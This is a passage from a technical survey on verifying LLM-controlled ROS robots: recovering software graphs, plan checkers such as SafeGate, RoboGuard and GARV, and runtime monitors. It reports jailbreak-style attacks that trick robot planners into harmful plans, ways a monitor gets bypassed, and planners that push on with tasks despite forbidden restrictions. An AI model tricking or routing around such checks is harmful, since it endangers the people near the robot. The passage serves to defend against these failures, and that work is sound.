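Most of the same researchers later built *ROSInfer* (Dürschmid, Timperley and colleagues, 2024), which recovers how nodes behave as well as how they are connected. They compared its results with 155 handwritten models. It found 95 per cent of the periodic behaviour, such as publishing ten times a second, and 86 per cent of the reactions to messages, but only 75 per cent of the behaviour that depends on a node's state. Latching belongs to this last group, since the gate's response to a command depends on whether someone has pressed stop. ROSInfer marks what it can't determine as unknown, and a companion tool runs the node to observe the missing values, but the observations cover only those runs.

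Results for ROS 2 are no better so far. *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems from Code* (Benchat, Briechle and colleagues, 2026) combined fixed extraction rules with language models. The tool recovered everything on a small artificial system without launch files. On a part of Autoware with about 14,000 lines of code, it recovered 55 per cent of the details of individual nodes and 35 per cent of the details of how launch files combine them. The code often created publishers through helper classes, which hid the ROS calls from the tool. The test covered only three types of node and counted details such as function names, so these percentages aren't comparable with ROSDiscover's.

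Language models do better at answering questions about an architecture. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, they averaged 98.22 per cent accuracy on three systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes. Most wrong answers concerned messages about parameter changes, a form of reconfiguration.

*ROS 2 Inspector*, a 2026 forum discussion about a new open-source analyser, describes what such a tool can miss. The developer lists topic names computed at run time, plugins, conditional behaviour and remappings made while the system runs. After a critic posted examples, the developer added to the list indirect inheritance, helper functions and templates, a C++ feature that leaves a type open until another part of the code fills it in. This was the tool's first release, and the developer wants later versions to distinguish known facts from inferences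 and unresolved cases. The critic thinks it best to run the robot and look at its graph. But that would probably miss the workshop robot's recovery publisher, so a team that wants a proof has to restrict the robot itself.

### Restrictions and repeated checks

The first restriction takes the least work to introduce. The team counts every "unknown" as a failure until someone resolves it, as with HAROS's wildcards. In the five systems that ROSDiscover analysed, this would have meant resolving about 165 calls in 77 nodes. Handwritten descriptions can resolve these calls but may be wrong, and Timperley and colleagues wrote descriptions that left out about 5 per cent of what they observed. Because code that the analysis never reaches produces no unknowns, the team should also count as a failure every instruction that loads a plugin or library by name.

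This requires a tool that detects its own gaps. Rafieian and colleagues used a language-model agent to find where the three Java analysers stop analysing, and inserted warnings there. In programs that weren't used to develop the warnings, they flagged 74 to 92 per cent of the missing calls. The warnings help a developer decide how far to trust a call graph, but they aren't enough for a proof.

A stricter team forbids dynamic features on the command path, so the gate and the driver load no plugins, look up no functions by name, and have their topic names written directly into the code. According to a survey that Timperley and colleagues cite, about 75 per cent of topic names in ROS code are already written this way. Existing code can be hard to convert. When Rafieian and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite Java programs to remove patterns that the analysers could not handle, the agent succeeded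 in 30 of 47 cases.

The ban can exempt the planner and executor if enforced permissions allow only the gate to reach the driver, and if the planner and executor run in separate processes and can't change those permissions. They can then keep their plugins and even run scripts written by a language model. The team gives up flexibility in the gate, though. A new smoothing method, for example, requires a new version of the gate and a new analysis.

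The team can freeze and sign the configuration so that the delivered robot matches the one it analysed. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of every program, library, launch file, parameter file and permission file, signs the list, and has the robot check its files against the signed list before the motors get power. The test bench's remapping would change a fingerprint, so the motors would stay off. A valid signature shows only that the team approved these files, so the check won't catch a mistake the team has signed. Signing also doesn't stop a program from changing a parameter after the check, so the gate and driver have to prevent that. Maintenance becomes harder too, because a technician can't adjust a speed limit on site without a new signature, and even urgent security updates have to wait for one.

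Every approved change then calls for re-verification. Running the analysis is a small part of the work. ROSDiscover took an average of 47 seconds to analyse a node and about two minutes to build and check the whole graph. If a change affects one node, the tool can reuse its results for the others and finish in under three minutes. But the team must also review any handwritten descriptions and manual exceptions that the change might have invalidated, and no tool reliably identifies them.

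Launch options can make re-verification much slower. Ten on/off options give 2^10, or 1,024, configurations, and checking them at two minutes each would take about 34 hours. The team can avoid this by removing the options that affect the command path or by delivering only a few fixed configurations.

### Enforcing the graph while the robot runs

Control-flow integrity makes a program keep to its call graph. The compiler inserts a test before every call through a function pointer or virtual method, and the program stops if the target isn't on a list of permitted functions. Related techniques protect return addresses. If the list contains only targets that the proof covers, the program can't make a call outside the proof. This also helps against memory errors, because a corrupted pointer could otherwise send the program straight to the line after the safety or confirmation check, along a path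 that isn't in any control-flow graph.

The inserted tests take a little computing time. If the analysis left a legitimate call out of the graph, the tests will halt the gate in the middle of a job, so the driver has to treat silence from the gate as a stop. The list of permitted functions can also be too broad. Some compilers permit any function of the right type, so a corrupted pointer could lead to another function that accepts a command. A plugin adds functions, so the team must either extend the list or do without the plugin. For a gate written in Python, the technique protects the interpreter but doesn't restrict which Python functions a script may call.

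The team can declare which connections should exist between nodes and compare that declaration with the running system. The ROSGraph Working Group, announced in *ROSGraph Working Group kickoff* (emersonknapp, 2025), develops tools for both steps. Its NoDL format describes a node's publishers, subscribers, services, actions and parameters. According to the changelog of English and Knapp's *ros2nodl*, a command that compares a running node with its description was released on 1 September 2026. It reports anything missing, extra, mismatched or impossible to verify.

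Recovery's description would list a publisher on `/requests` and none on `/motor`. If the old line of code were still there, the comparison would pass at start-up and report an extra publisher only after the robot had been stuck for thirty seconds. ROS has a graph monitor that checks the whole system continuously, but it may still detect the new publisher only after that publisher's first command has reached the driver.

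The comparison also ignores the current values of parameters, so it won't detect a program raising the driver's speed scaling. It does check whether a parameter is read-only, and the team can declare the speed scaling read-only. NoDL checks the connections in the graph but doesn't prove that the nodes behave correctly or on time.

Declarations are more useful for a proof if a tool can check them before the robot starts. NoDL has this check on its roadmap, and one company has already built something similar for its own robots. *Declarative node interfaces + Static recovery of the ROS Graph* describes three of the company's packages, which generate the code for publishers and subscribers from a declaration and derive the complete graph without launching the robot. A team has to rewrite all its launch files to use them. Programmers could presumably still create an undeclared publisher by hand,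 but the team can keep it from reaching the driver by deriving the permission files from the same declarations.

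## Can a plan be verified before the robot carries it out?

The gate checks one command at a time, so it can catch a bad plan late. Suppose the task planner omits the step where the joiner confirms the handover of a knife. The robot drives to the tool wall, picks up the knife and drives to the bench before the gate blocks the arm from extending. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot is left next to the joiner, holding the knife, with no instructions for putting it down. A check of the whole plan would have found the missing confirmation before the robot moved. The gate would still be needed, because recovery's "back away" command never appeared in any plan.

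### Step lists and scripts

Suppose the planner can use only four actions: `drive(place)`, `pick_up(tool)`, `ask(tool)`, which asks the joiner to confirm a handover, and `hand_over(tool)`. A plan is a list of these actions, with places and tools from a fixed inventory. It contains no loops, so a verifier can check it step by step and always reach a verdict. Plans can also include branches, and loops with a maximum number of rounds. The verifier then has more cases to check, but still a finite number.

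A language model that writes Python could instead produce this:

```
for job in read_jobs(note):
    getattr(robot, job.action)(job.tool)
```

Whether a script hands over a blade may depend on a note the robot hasn't read yet. No verifier can answer such questions for every script, for the same reason that no tool can compute an exact call graph for every program. A verifier therefore has to reject the scripts it can't analyse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes a method that converts generated robot programs into automata and model-checks them. The method also proves that combinations of verified programs obey the rules, under stated assumptions. Its verdict can be trusted only if the automaton includes everything the program can do.

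A small plan language helps only if the executor, which interprets the plan, offers no other route to the driver. For example, a developer might add an action `say(text)` and implement it by pasting the text into a shell command. A plan with only a `say` step could then start any program on the executor's computer, including one that publishes motor commands. The verifier would approve the plan because its description of `say` covers only speech. To rule this out, the team has to analyse the code of each action and enforce the permissions on `/motor`.

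The executor must also carry out the plan that the verifier approved. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that an AI agent may revise its plans, instructions or generated code while it works, so what runs may differ from what was analysed. As with motor commands, the workshop team can have the executor accept plans only from the verifier, and send every revised plan through the verifier again.

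### A fallback that skips the question

A behaviour tree is also written in a small language, but it reacts to events, so a single tree has many possible executions. The robot runs through the tree from the root several times a second, and each pass is called a tick. The leaves test conditions or perform actions, and each one returns success, failure or "running". A sequence runs its children in order until one fails or is still running, while a selector, or fallback, runs them in order until one succeeds or is still running.

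A developer writes this tree for the knife:

```
Selector
    Sequence
        Ask the joiner to confirm
        Hand over at normal speed
    Hand over at low speed
```

The last line is there because the arm sometimes fails to reach the joiner at normal speed, and a slower second attempt usually works. But a selector moves on to its next child after any failure. If the joiner says no, the question fails, which makes the sequence fail, so the robot hands over the knife at low speed.

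An engineer can find this mistake by walking from each hazardous leaf up to the root. Where the path passes through a sequence, all the earlier children must have succeeded. Where it passes through a selector, all the earlier children must have failed. The path from "Hand over at low speed" passes only through the selector, so nothing on it guarantees a yes. The repaired tree asks first and puts both attempts behind the question:

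```
Sequence
    Ask the joiner to confirm
    Selector
        Hand over at normal speed
        Hand over at low speed
```

This reasoning is the tree's version of the dominator test, and it has a similar weakness when an action lasts for several ticks. Some sequences have memory, so they resume at the child that was still running and skip the earlier ones. Developers like this because otherwise the robot might ask the joiner again at every tick. But if the joiner confirms and then changes their mind while the arm is extending, a sequence with memory doesn't recheck the confirmation. It would be better to store the answer, let the joiner withdraw it, and have the tree read the stored answer at every tick.

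In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) found a fault of this kind in a published behaviour tree for a drone. Their tool of the same name translates a tree, a description of its surroundings and a set of temporal-logic rules into a model for the model checker nuXmv. They recreated the drone's tree and added the rule that the drone must land whenever its battery is critical. nuXmv found a counterexample in which the battery became critical while the drone was responding to a low battery. The tree resumed the branch it had been running and skipped the battery checks, so the landing action never started. An earlier analysis of the drone with a different tool had not reported the fault because none of its rules covered the battery.

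On the workshop robot, the rule would be `G(handing_over → confirmed)`, where `handing_over` is true while either handover action is active. For the developer's first tree, the model checker would return a trace in which the joiner says no and the arm extends.

Trees can grow large, which makes them harder to check. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) presented the first version of the BehaVerify tool, which handled models with just over 100 nodes. The current version models a whole tick as one step instead of giving each node its own step. On an artificial tree with 2,055 nodes, it checked a rule in 2.24 seconds in one temporal logic and in about 154 seconds in linear temporal logic. With one step per node, the same tool exceeded its five-minute limit at 519 nodes. Rewriting a tree can also speed up checking. When the researchers moved the drone's memory from the nodes into ordinary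 variables, the number of reachable states fell from about 7.5 million to about 95,000, and a check of the drone's height took half a second instead of 87 seconds.

These results depend on how the robot's software interprets the tree. BehaVerify follows the behaviour of the library PyTrees, in which a plain sequence rechecks its earlier children. The library BehaviorTree.cpp calls this a reactive sequence. PyTrees has no equivalent of BehaviorTree.cpp's sequence with memory, so Serbinowska and colleagues could only approximate the drone's tree. Checking a tree under one library's rules proves little about a robot that runs it under another's. BehaVerify also assumes that the surroundings change only between ticks, so its model does not cover a joiner pressing the stop button during a tick.

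A tree that contains a neural network can still be verified if the network has few enough possible inputs. Serbinowska and colleagues let a network steer a simulated drone on a grid of ten by ten squares. Its inputs were the drone's position and its goal, which gives 10,000 combinations, so the tool ran the network on all of them and put the outputs into the model as a table. For two networks, the tool proved that the drone never enters a square with an obstacle, but for only one of them could it also prove that the drone always reaches its goals. The other network had chosen the right action in 99.95 per cent of its training cases, yet the tool found a counterexample in which the drone stops forever. A language model takes free text as input, which has too many possibilities to list in such a table.

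### A four-step handover, step by step

A verifier can check a step list by symbolic execution, working through the steps on a description of the world instead of on the robot. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SafeGate that uses this method. Besides invariants, SafeGate uses guards, which must hold just before a particular action, and abort conditions, which must never become true.

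The workshop team writes one guard and one invariant:

- `G((hand_over(x) ∧ blade(x)) → confirmed(x))`: the robot hands over a blade only after a confirmation.
- `G((holding(x) ∧ blade(x)) → sheathed(x))`: the robot holds a blade only if its sheath is on.

The verifier also needs a description of what each action requires and changes. `pick_up` requires an empty gripper. `drive` changes the robot's location and cancels any confirmation, because the joiner may have turned away during the drive. At the start, the knife hangs on the tool wall in its sheath, the gripper is empty, and nobody has confirmed anything.

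| Step | State after the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `drive(tool_wall)` | At the wall, gripper empty | Both rules hold |
| `pick_up(knife)` | At the wall, holding the sheathed knife | Both rules hold |
| `drive(bench)` | At the bench, holding the sheathed knife | Both rules hold |
| `hand_over(knife)` | Not reached | Guard fails: no confirmation |

The verifier rejects the plan and reports which step broke which rule, so the planner can use this to repair it. If the planner puts `ask(knife)` at the beginning, the plan fails again because driving cancels the confirmation. If it puts the question just before the handover, the answer is still unknown during verification, so the verifier represents it by a symbol and follows both possibilities. The guard holds after a yes, but after a no the executor must abandon the rest of the plan. The team can prove this property of the executor's code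 with the test for the permitted branch.

Symbols can also stand for numbers. Suppose the joiner will be between 0.4 and 1.2 metres from the arm, and a rule requires at least 0.5 metres. The verifier can pass the range and the rule to a constraint solver such as Z3, which SafeGate uses. The solver looks for a distance within the range that breaks the rule. In this example it would find one, such as 0.45 metres. When it finds none, the rule holds for every distance in the range.

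To check rules about the order of events, the verifier must track earlier events. It can convert each rule into an automaton and update it at every step of the plan. If a person must confirm each handover, the automaton starts in the state "waiting" and moves to "allowed" after a yes. A handover in "allowed" returns it to "waiting", while a handover in "waiting" moves it to "violated". Without the return to "waiting", one yes would cover every later handover. Violations of some other rules can be detected only at the end of the plan. For example, if the robot must return every tool it takes, the verifier has to process the last step before it can determine that a tool was not returned.

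*VASO* (2026), which checks the skills that language models write for robots, uses the rule `G(people_observed → X stop)` for a wheeled robot, where X means "at the next step". In a step list, the next step may be ten seconds away, so passing this check doesn't show how quickly the robot will stop. The team still needs the time limit δ for the gate.

### Who writes the rules?

The team can write its two rules by hand. Robots in homes or hospitals receive more varied requests, so researchers have used language models to produce rules as well as plans. The verifier is an ordinary program that always gives the same verdict on the same plan and rules, and an engineer can analyse its code. The language model offers no comparable assurance that a rule means what a person intended, so a plan can be proved to follow the rules and still do something that person wanted to prevent.

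Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, measured the difference. In their system, Safety Chip, a person states restrictions in English, and GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic. An expert checks the formulas, and the system combines them into an automaton. GPT-4 also serves as the planner. When it proposes an action that would violate a restriction, the automaton blocks the action, and the planner receives an explanation and tries again. The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks with one to five restrictions each. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation, first for restrictions on the order in which the robot visits rooms and then for more varied restrictions on household objects.

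| How the planner received the restrictions | Rooms | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 38% | 30% |
| In its instructions, in English | 56% | 56% |
| Through the automaton, with unchecked translations | 84% | 94% |
| Through the automaton, with expert-checked translations | 100% | 100% |

In both of the last two rows, the automaton enforced the formulas it was given, but some of the unchecked formulas were wrong. The 100 per cent follows from the design if the formulas are right and the system always has accurate information about the state of the world. Here, the simulator supplied that information.

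The researchers then gave a real robot up to ten restrictions per task. With expert-checked formulas, Safety Chip was safe in every run. A planner that received the restrictions in English was safe in 34 per cent of runs, and a language model that wrote Python code was safe in 55 per cent. With more than five restrictions, these rates fell to 0 and 40 per cent. When a restriction contradicted the task, the other two systems tried to complete the task anyway, whereas Safety Chip gave up.

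One of the paper's examples shows how easily a translation can change a sentence's meaning. "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes `¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)`. The formula uses the strong until, so a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone violates it. It also has "freezer" in place of "fridge", perhaps because of how the simulated kitchen labels its appliances. An expert would probably notice both differences, but only by comparing the formula with the sentence.

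Another way to reduce translation errors is to have a language model translate an instruction several times and take a vote. SELP (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) groups the resulting formulas that are logically equivalent and keeps the largest group. This removes occasional errors, but it can't correct a misreading that the model makes most of the time. While the model writes the plan, an automaton rules out continuations that would violate the formula. According to *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), SELP reached 95.2 per cent safety on simulated drone navigation, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-4 without these constraints.

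Some systems, such as the farm-robot pipeline in *As You Wish* (2026), use language models to write both the plan and the rules for verifying it. If the two models misunderstand the farmer in the same way, the flawed plan passes verification. Newer language models haven't clearly solved this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was accurate remained unresolved.

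### RoboGuard's 2.3 per cent and 39 per cent

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues developed RoboGuard, which protects a robot against users who try to trick its planner (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). A second language model, GPT-4o, turns a few general rules and the robot's current map of places, objects and people into specific formulas, without ever seeing the user's request. For example, "do not harm anyone" might become a ban on driving to the place where a person is standing. An automaton then checks the plan against the formulas, and if the plan breaks one, the robot doesn't carry it out.

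The researchers prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof covers the automaton but not the language model that writes the formulas. They attribute RoboGuard's remaining failures to cases where the model produced no suitable formula. In some tests, the model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step, the share of successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

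In simulation, an attack that automatically composes deceptive requests got the unprotected planner to produce harmful plans in 92.3 per cent of attempts. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3 per cent, or 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see its internal state, and still allowed all the safe tasks. But when Obi and colleagues compared RoboGuard with SafeGate, RoboGuard accepted 39 per cent of the unsafe commands.

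SafeGate starts earlier than the other systems, by checking the command itself. A language model checks the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving for hazards. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, then applies a fixed set of rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, refers it to a person if important information or a suitable template is missing, and otherwise accepts it. The templates for an accepted command supply the invariants, guards and abort conditions for checking the plan, and a monitor applies them again during execution.

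The benchmark has 230 commands, of which 83 are safe and 100 unsafe, with most of the rest ambiguous.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |

RoboGuard's two results come from different tests. Ravichandran and colleagues used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person, spying on someone or entering a forbidden area, each phrased in ten ways. RoboGuard's three general rules, to respect privacy, avoid physical harm and stay out of hazardous areas, fitted these behaviours well. SafeGate's benchmark uses ordinary assistance, navigation and handling tasks, in which the danger may come from a combination of circumstances. A request to bring someone a bottle breaks no general rule, but it can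 be dangerous if nobody knows what the bottle contains or who will drink from it. In a separate simulation with 30 hazardous tasks of this sort, RoboGuard accepted 28.

RoboGuard normally checks a plan against a map that the robot keeps updating, but in SafeGate's benchmark it applied prepared constraints to a command and a description of the scene. The benchmark also had no planner that might refuse a request before it reached RoboGuard. In RoboGuard's own tests, the planner refused almost 99 per cent of the harmful requests that the user made openly, so only the deceptive ones really tested RoboGuard. Both percentages can therefore be correct, and neither contradicts the theorem, since a plan can satisfy every formula and still be dangerous.

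The same caution applies to SafeGate's 0 per cent. The team that built the system also created the benchmark and the first set of templates. Even if future commands resembled the benchmark exactly, 0 failures in 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. GPT-4o and Gemini accepted no unsafe commands either, so SafeGate's advantage over them is that it accepted more of the safe ones. The benchmark tested only the decision whether to accept a command, not the symbolic execution of plans, which the researchers tried on a real robot without reporting figures.

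SafeGate's fixed rules make its decisions predictable, but they can't make up for a hazard that the language model fails to identify. If the model's output doesn't include the fact that an awl is sharp, no rule for rejection applies, and SafeGate accepts the command. Obi and colleagues criticise verification against prepared rules because it misses whatever the engineer didn't think of, but their own system has a similar gap when the model fails to identify a hazard and no template happens to cover it.

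### What `drive(bench)` leaves out

A verifier can also approve an unsafe plan when every rule is correct. The action `drive(bench)` specifies a destination but not a route. If an apprentice is kneeling in the aisle by the saw and a rule forbids the robot to enter that aisle, the verifier will find no violation in the plan, even if the shortest route to the bench goes through the aisle.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that expands each action before checking it, using a map of places and connections and a contract that states which routes and side effects each action may have. The method then searches all combinations of the robot's location, the state of the rule's automaton and the current position in the plan. A workshop with eight places, an automaton with three states and a plan with four steps (five positions, counting the end) give at most 8 × 3 × 5 = 120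 combinations. If no combination the robot can reach breaks the rule, the method issues a certificate. Otherwise it returns a route that breaks the rule and, if the team can dictate the robot's route, looks for the shortest safe one.

Verification has to cover every route the contract allows, not just the one the navigation software currently prefers. In one of the researchers' test cases, a safe route and a route through the forbidden area were equally short. GARV refused the certificate because the contract allowed both.

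In 12 cases designed to hide a hazard between the start and the destination, the ordinary check accepted every plan, while GARV exposed every hazard. GARV also gave the expected verdict on 16 control cases. The researchers then combined a language-model planner with an unmodified copy of RoboGuard. In all four maps, RoboGuard's language model wrote the correct formula, which banned the robot from a construction area. RoboGuard still accepted two of the 14 plans whose routes led through that area, because the plans named only the destination. Five other plans produced no verdict, which a robot has to treat as a refusal, because the planner wrote its `inspect` actions in a format that the checker couldn't read.

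Das and colleagues tested the search by comparing its results with a list of every route on small maps, and the two agreed in all 160 comparisons. For a simple forbidden area, GARV found the same detours as a program that deletes the area from the map. GARV is more useful when a rule depends on what the robot has already done, such as allowing it into an area only after it passes a checkpoint. The certificate doesn't cover a passage missing from the map, or an action that does more than its contract states. The tests used fixed maps and no physical robot, so they don't show how often real maps and contracts are wrong.

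*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out that when a planner builds a plan directly from a formula, its guarantee holds only relative to the translated rule, the match between the rule's words and real objects, and the modelled actions. The same is true of a verifier that checks a finished plan.

### Checking a plan while the model is still thinking

In *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a person supplies the rules and the descriptions of the actions, so the language model only has to propose plans. The method is meant for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may find a good plan and then abandon it. In one group of tasks about operating a lift, 84.4 per cent of the largest model's failures came after a valid plan had already appeared in its reasoning.

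SafeInferCom pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction, and has it write down its plan so far. A conventional plan validator then checks this plan step by step against the formal description of the task. If the plan is valid, SafeInferCom ends the reasoning and returns the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the model receives the error message and continues reasoning. If the same error occurs three times in a row, the model has to rethink its whole approach.

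On 500 planning tasks, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, produced a valid plan in 82.8 per cent of cases by itself and in 93.2 per cent with SafeInferCom. Checking the finished plan and letting the model try again, for up to three rounds, achieved 92.6 per cent, so for this model the interruptions alone were only slightly better than checking afterwards. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 98.4 per cent. A valid plan here mostly means one whose steps are possible and reach the goal. None of the tasks involved asking a person for permission.

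Failures here have different consequences than in RoboGuard or SafeGate. The validator rejected the plans for the eight unsolved tasks, so a robot would have stayed where it was. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches for plans without a language model, solved all 500 tasks. A team that already has a complete formal description of its tasks may therefore not need a language model to plan them. Xu and colleagues consider the model useful in settings such as VirtualHome, a household simulator for which they had a validator but no ready-made planner. There, the combined method raised the largest model's success rate from 34 to 61 per cent.

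The workshop team can divide the work in the same way. The language model turns the joiner's request into a list of steps, while the team writes the rules, the action descriptions and the list of tools that the robot may hand over without asking. If the model mistakes "pencil" for "chisel" and omits the step that asks for confirmation, the verifier rejects the plan because chisels aren't on the list. But if the robot's camera has labelled a chisel as a pencil, the plan contains `hand_over(pencil)` and passes every check.

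## What can a monitor guarantee while the robot runs?

A runtime monitor watches execution and reports, blocks or replaces actions that break a rule. It could catch the chisel that the camera labelled as a pencil, for example by weighing the object in the gripper and blocking the handover if it is too heavy to be a pencil. The workshop robot's gate is also a monitor, and its rules for stops and confirmations fit into a small state machine.

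### Three states and three traces

In the state `ready`, the robot may move but may not hand over a blade. In `confirmed`, it may also hand over the one blade the joiner has agreed to. In `stopped`, it may not move at all. The table lists what the gate does with each event.

| Event | In `ready` | In `confirmed` | In `stopped` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `confirm` | Go to `confirmed` | Stay | Stay |
| `expire` | Stay | Go to `ready` | Stay |
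| `drive` | Allow | Allow, go to `ready` | Block |
| `hand_over` | Block | Allow, go to `ready` | Block |
| `stop` | Go to `stopped` | Go to `stopped` | Stay |
| `reset` | Stay | Stay | Go to `ready` |

The table covers a single blade and treats the whole handover as one command. In the first trace, the planner sends the same handover twice:

`confirm · hand_over · hand_over`

The gate goes to `confirmed`, allows the first handover and returns to `ready`, so it blocks the second. In the next trace, someone presses the stop button after the joiner has agreed:

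`confirm · stop · hand_over · reset · hand_over`

The gate blocks the first handover because the robot is in `stopped`. The reset leads to `ready`, not back to `confirmed`, so the gate also blocks the second handover, and the joiner has to confirm again.

For the last trace, suppose recovery still has its old publisher on `/motor`:

`stop · back_away`

The gate receives the stop and goes to `stopped`. Recovery sends its command straight to the driver, and the robot reverses. Because the command never reaches the gate, the gate stays in `stopped`, and its log contains no violation.

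### What can a monitor enforce in theory?

The simplest monitor can only halt a program that is about to break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, the kind of rule that an execution breaks at a definite moment and can't repair afterwards. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes a single execution, so that execution alone must determine whether the program has followed the rule. This excludes rules about leaking information, which depend on what the program would have done with other inputs.
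2. The monitor doesn't know the future. If the execution so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to halt the program even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end before that step.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The team's liveness property, that every approved command is eventually sent or loses its approval, fails the third because a command might still be sent no matter how long it has waited.

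A monitor that can only refuse commands can't enforce every safety property. One it can't enforce is "The robot halts within half a second of a stop." If the robot is still rolling when the half-second ends, the passing of time breaks the rule, and the monitor can't block that. A monitor needs control over the events that would violate its rule. The gate controls commands, but it can only observe clocks, people and obstacles.

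Schneider also showed that several halting monitors in a row enforce all their rules together. The team could therefore write one monitor for stops and another for confirmations. If a monitor can change commands, the combination is no longer guaranteed to enforce both rules, because the second monitor may change a command into one that breaks the first monitor's rule.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors with more powers. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, as the gate does. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, so that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of executions that already obeyed the rule. Without transparency, a gate that blocks everything would qualify.

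An edit automaton can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. For example, it can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It holds back each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both, so an unconfirmed payment never leaves the system.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this example to show what a gate on a language-model agent can't do. Such a gate decides on each email or payment before it takes effect. If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back if the confirmation never appears. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed it. Ray proves that these gates can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permissible histories they can recognise with their memory. This memory consists of a finite set of states, a limited number of stored values, and counters, such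 as one for the amount paid to each recipient. The workshop gate needs its three states and one stored value, the identity of the confirmed tool. Letting a gate replace actions doesn't let it enforce any more rules, although the agent may get more done.

The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as "is this object a blade?" If the answers come from a camera and a classifier, the gate will sometimes block a pencil or let a chisel through. The team can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and Ray applies a classical statistical result to show that there is a best possible trade-off for any given information. The error rates are also hard to measure in advance, because a planner may respond to a block by proposing something else. If the gate blocks it from handing over the chisel, it might propose putting the chisel down beside the joiner's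 hand, a case that tests without the gate would never have included.

### When the action is physical

Suppose the workshop has a rule that the robot must eventually return every tool it picks up. An edit automaton would hold back `pick_up(knife)` until it received `put_back(knife)`. But the executor waits for the gripper's sensor to detect a knife before it continues, so it never sends the second command. A delayed grasp would also be dangerous, because the gripper would close on whatever was there by then.

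Physical actions also take time. The arm needs perhaps two seconds to extend, and a person can step in front of it after one second. The single `hand_over` event in the table therefore has to become a series of speed commands, each of which the gate can block.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. Ray's theorem assumes a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, which is reasonable for an email. But a robot may keep rolling at its last speed, so its monitor must replace the blocked action with a safe one, such as the gate's zero-speed command.

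Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to insert a missing action that requires data it can't produce, such as a password. It can't produce a person's consent either. The gate may halt the arm by itself, but if it inserted a `confirm` event to let a plan continue, it would violate the rule that a person must confirm.

### Checking requests on the way to the motors

In the early 2000s, LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, put a request checker called R2C between its robots' planning and functional levels. The functional level consisted of modules that each handled one task, such as reading the laser scanner or driving the wheels. R2C controlled which requests from the planning level could run, and in what combinations. Because R2C sat on top of existing modules, it could control when a module started a service but not what the module did internally, according to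 Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*.

They replaced R2C with a controller generated by BIP, a framework for building systems from components. The engineer models each module as a set of states and transitions, then adds connectors that specify which transitions may happen together and under what conditions. BIP turns this model into a program that calls the modules' original code. While the robot runs, a central engine works out which transitions the model permits and triggers one. Components communicate only through this engine, so no modelled component has a direct connection to another that could bypass the conditions.

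The researchers tried this on DALA, a wheeled robot, with the four modules it needs to drive around obstacles. One rule lets the wheel module follow speed commands only after the navigation module has completed a "go to" request. Another lets the navigation module accept such a request only after its parameters and speed have been set. The researchers also used the same model for checks before the run. A model checker proved that the navigation module runs its start-up steps in the right order. A second tool reported several potential deadlocks, but the researchers showed that the robot can't reach any of them.

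The navigation module must also not use an obstacle map more than 20 milliseconds old. The map module runs every 40 milliseconds, so a map could be too old unless the two modules are coordinated. The engineer can write the limit into the connector, which then enforces it, or check whether the modules' timing already satisfies it. The laser module produces a scan only every 200 milliseconds, so a recent map may still contain old measurements. The scan's age needs a separate limit.

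The generated controller drove DALA both in simulation and in reality. Bensalem and colleagues judged it fast enough for a simple but complete experiment and gave no overhead figures. The controller could use only one processor, and the model did not include the planning level.

BIP requires a model of every module. Huang, Erdogan and colleagues built *ROSRV*, which adds monitors to an existing ROS 1 robot without changing its programs. In ROS 1, each publisher registers its address with a central program called the Master, which passes the address to each subscriber. ROSRV hides the real Master behind a firewall and puts its own in front. When a subscriber requests a publisher's address, ROSRV's Master returns the address of a monitor instead. The monitor receives the messages first and can forward, change or drop them.

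This would have caught the workshop robot's forgotten path, because recovery would have had to register its publisher, and ROSRV would have routed its commands through a monitor. ROS 2 has no Master to replace, so a team using it needs another way to redirect the messages.

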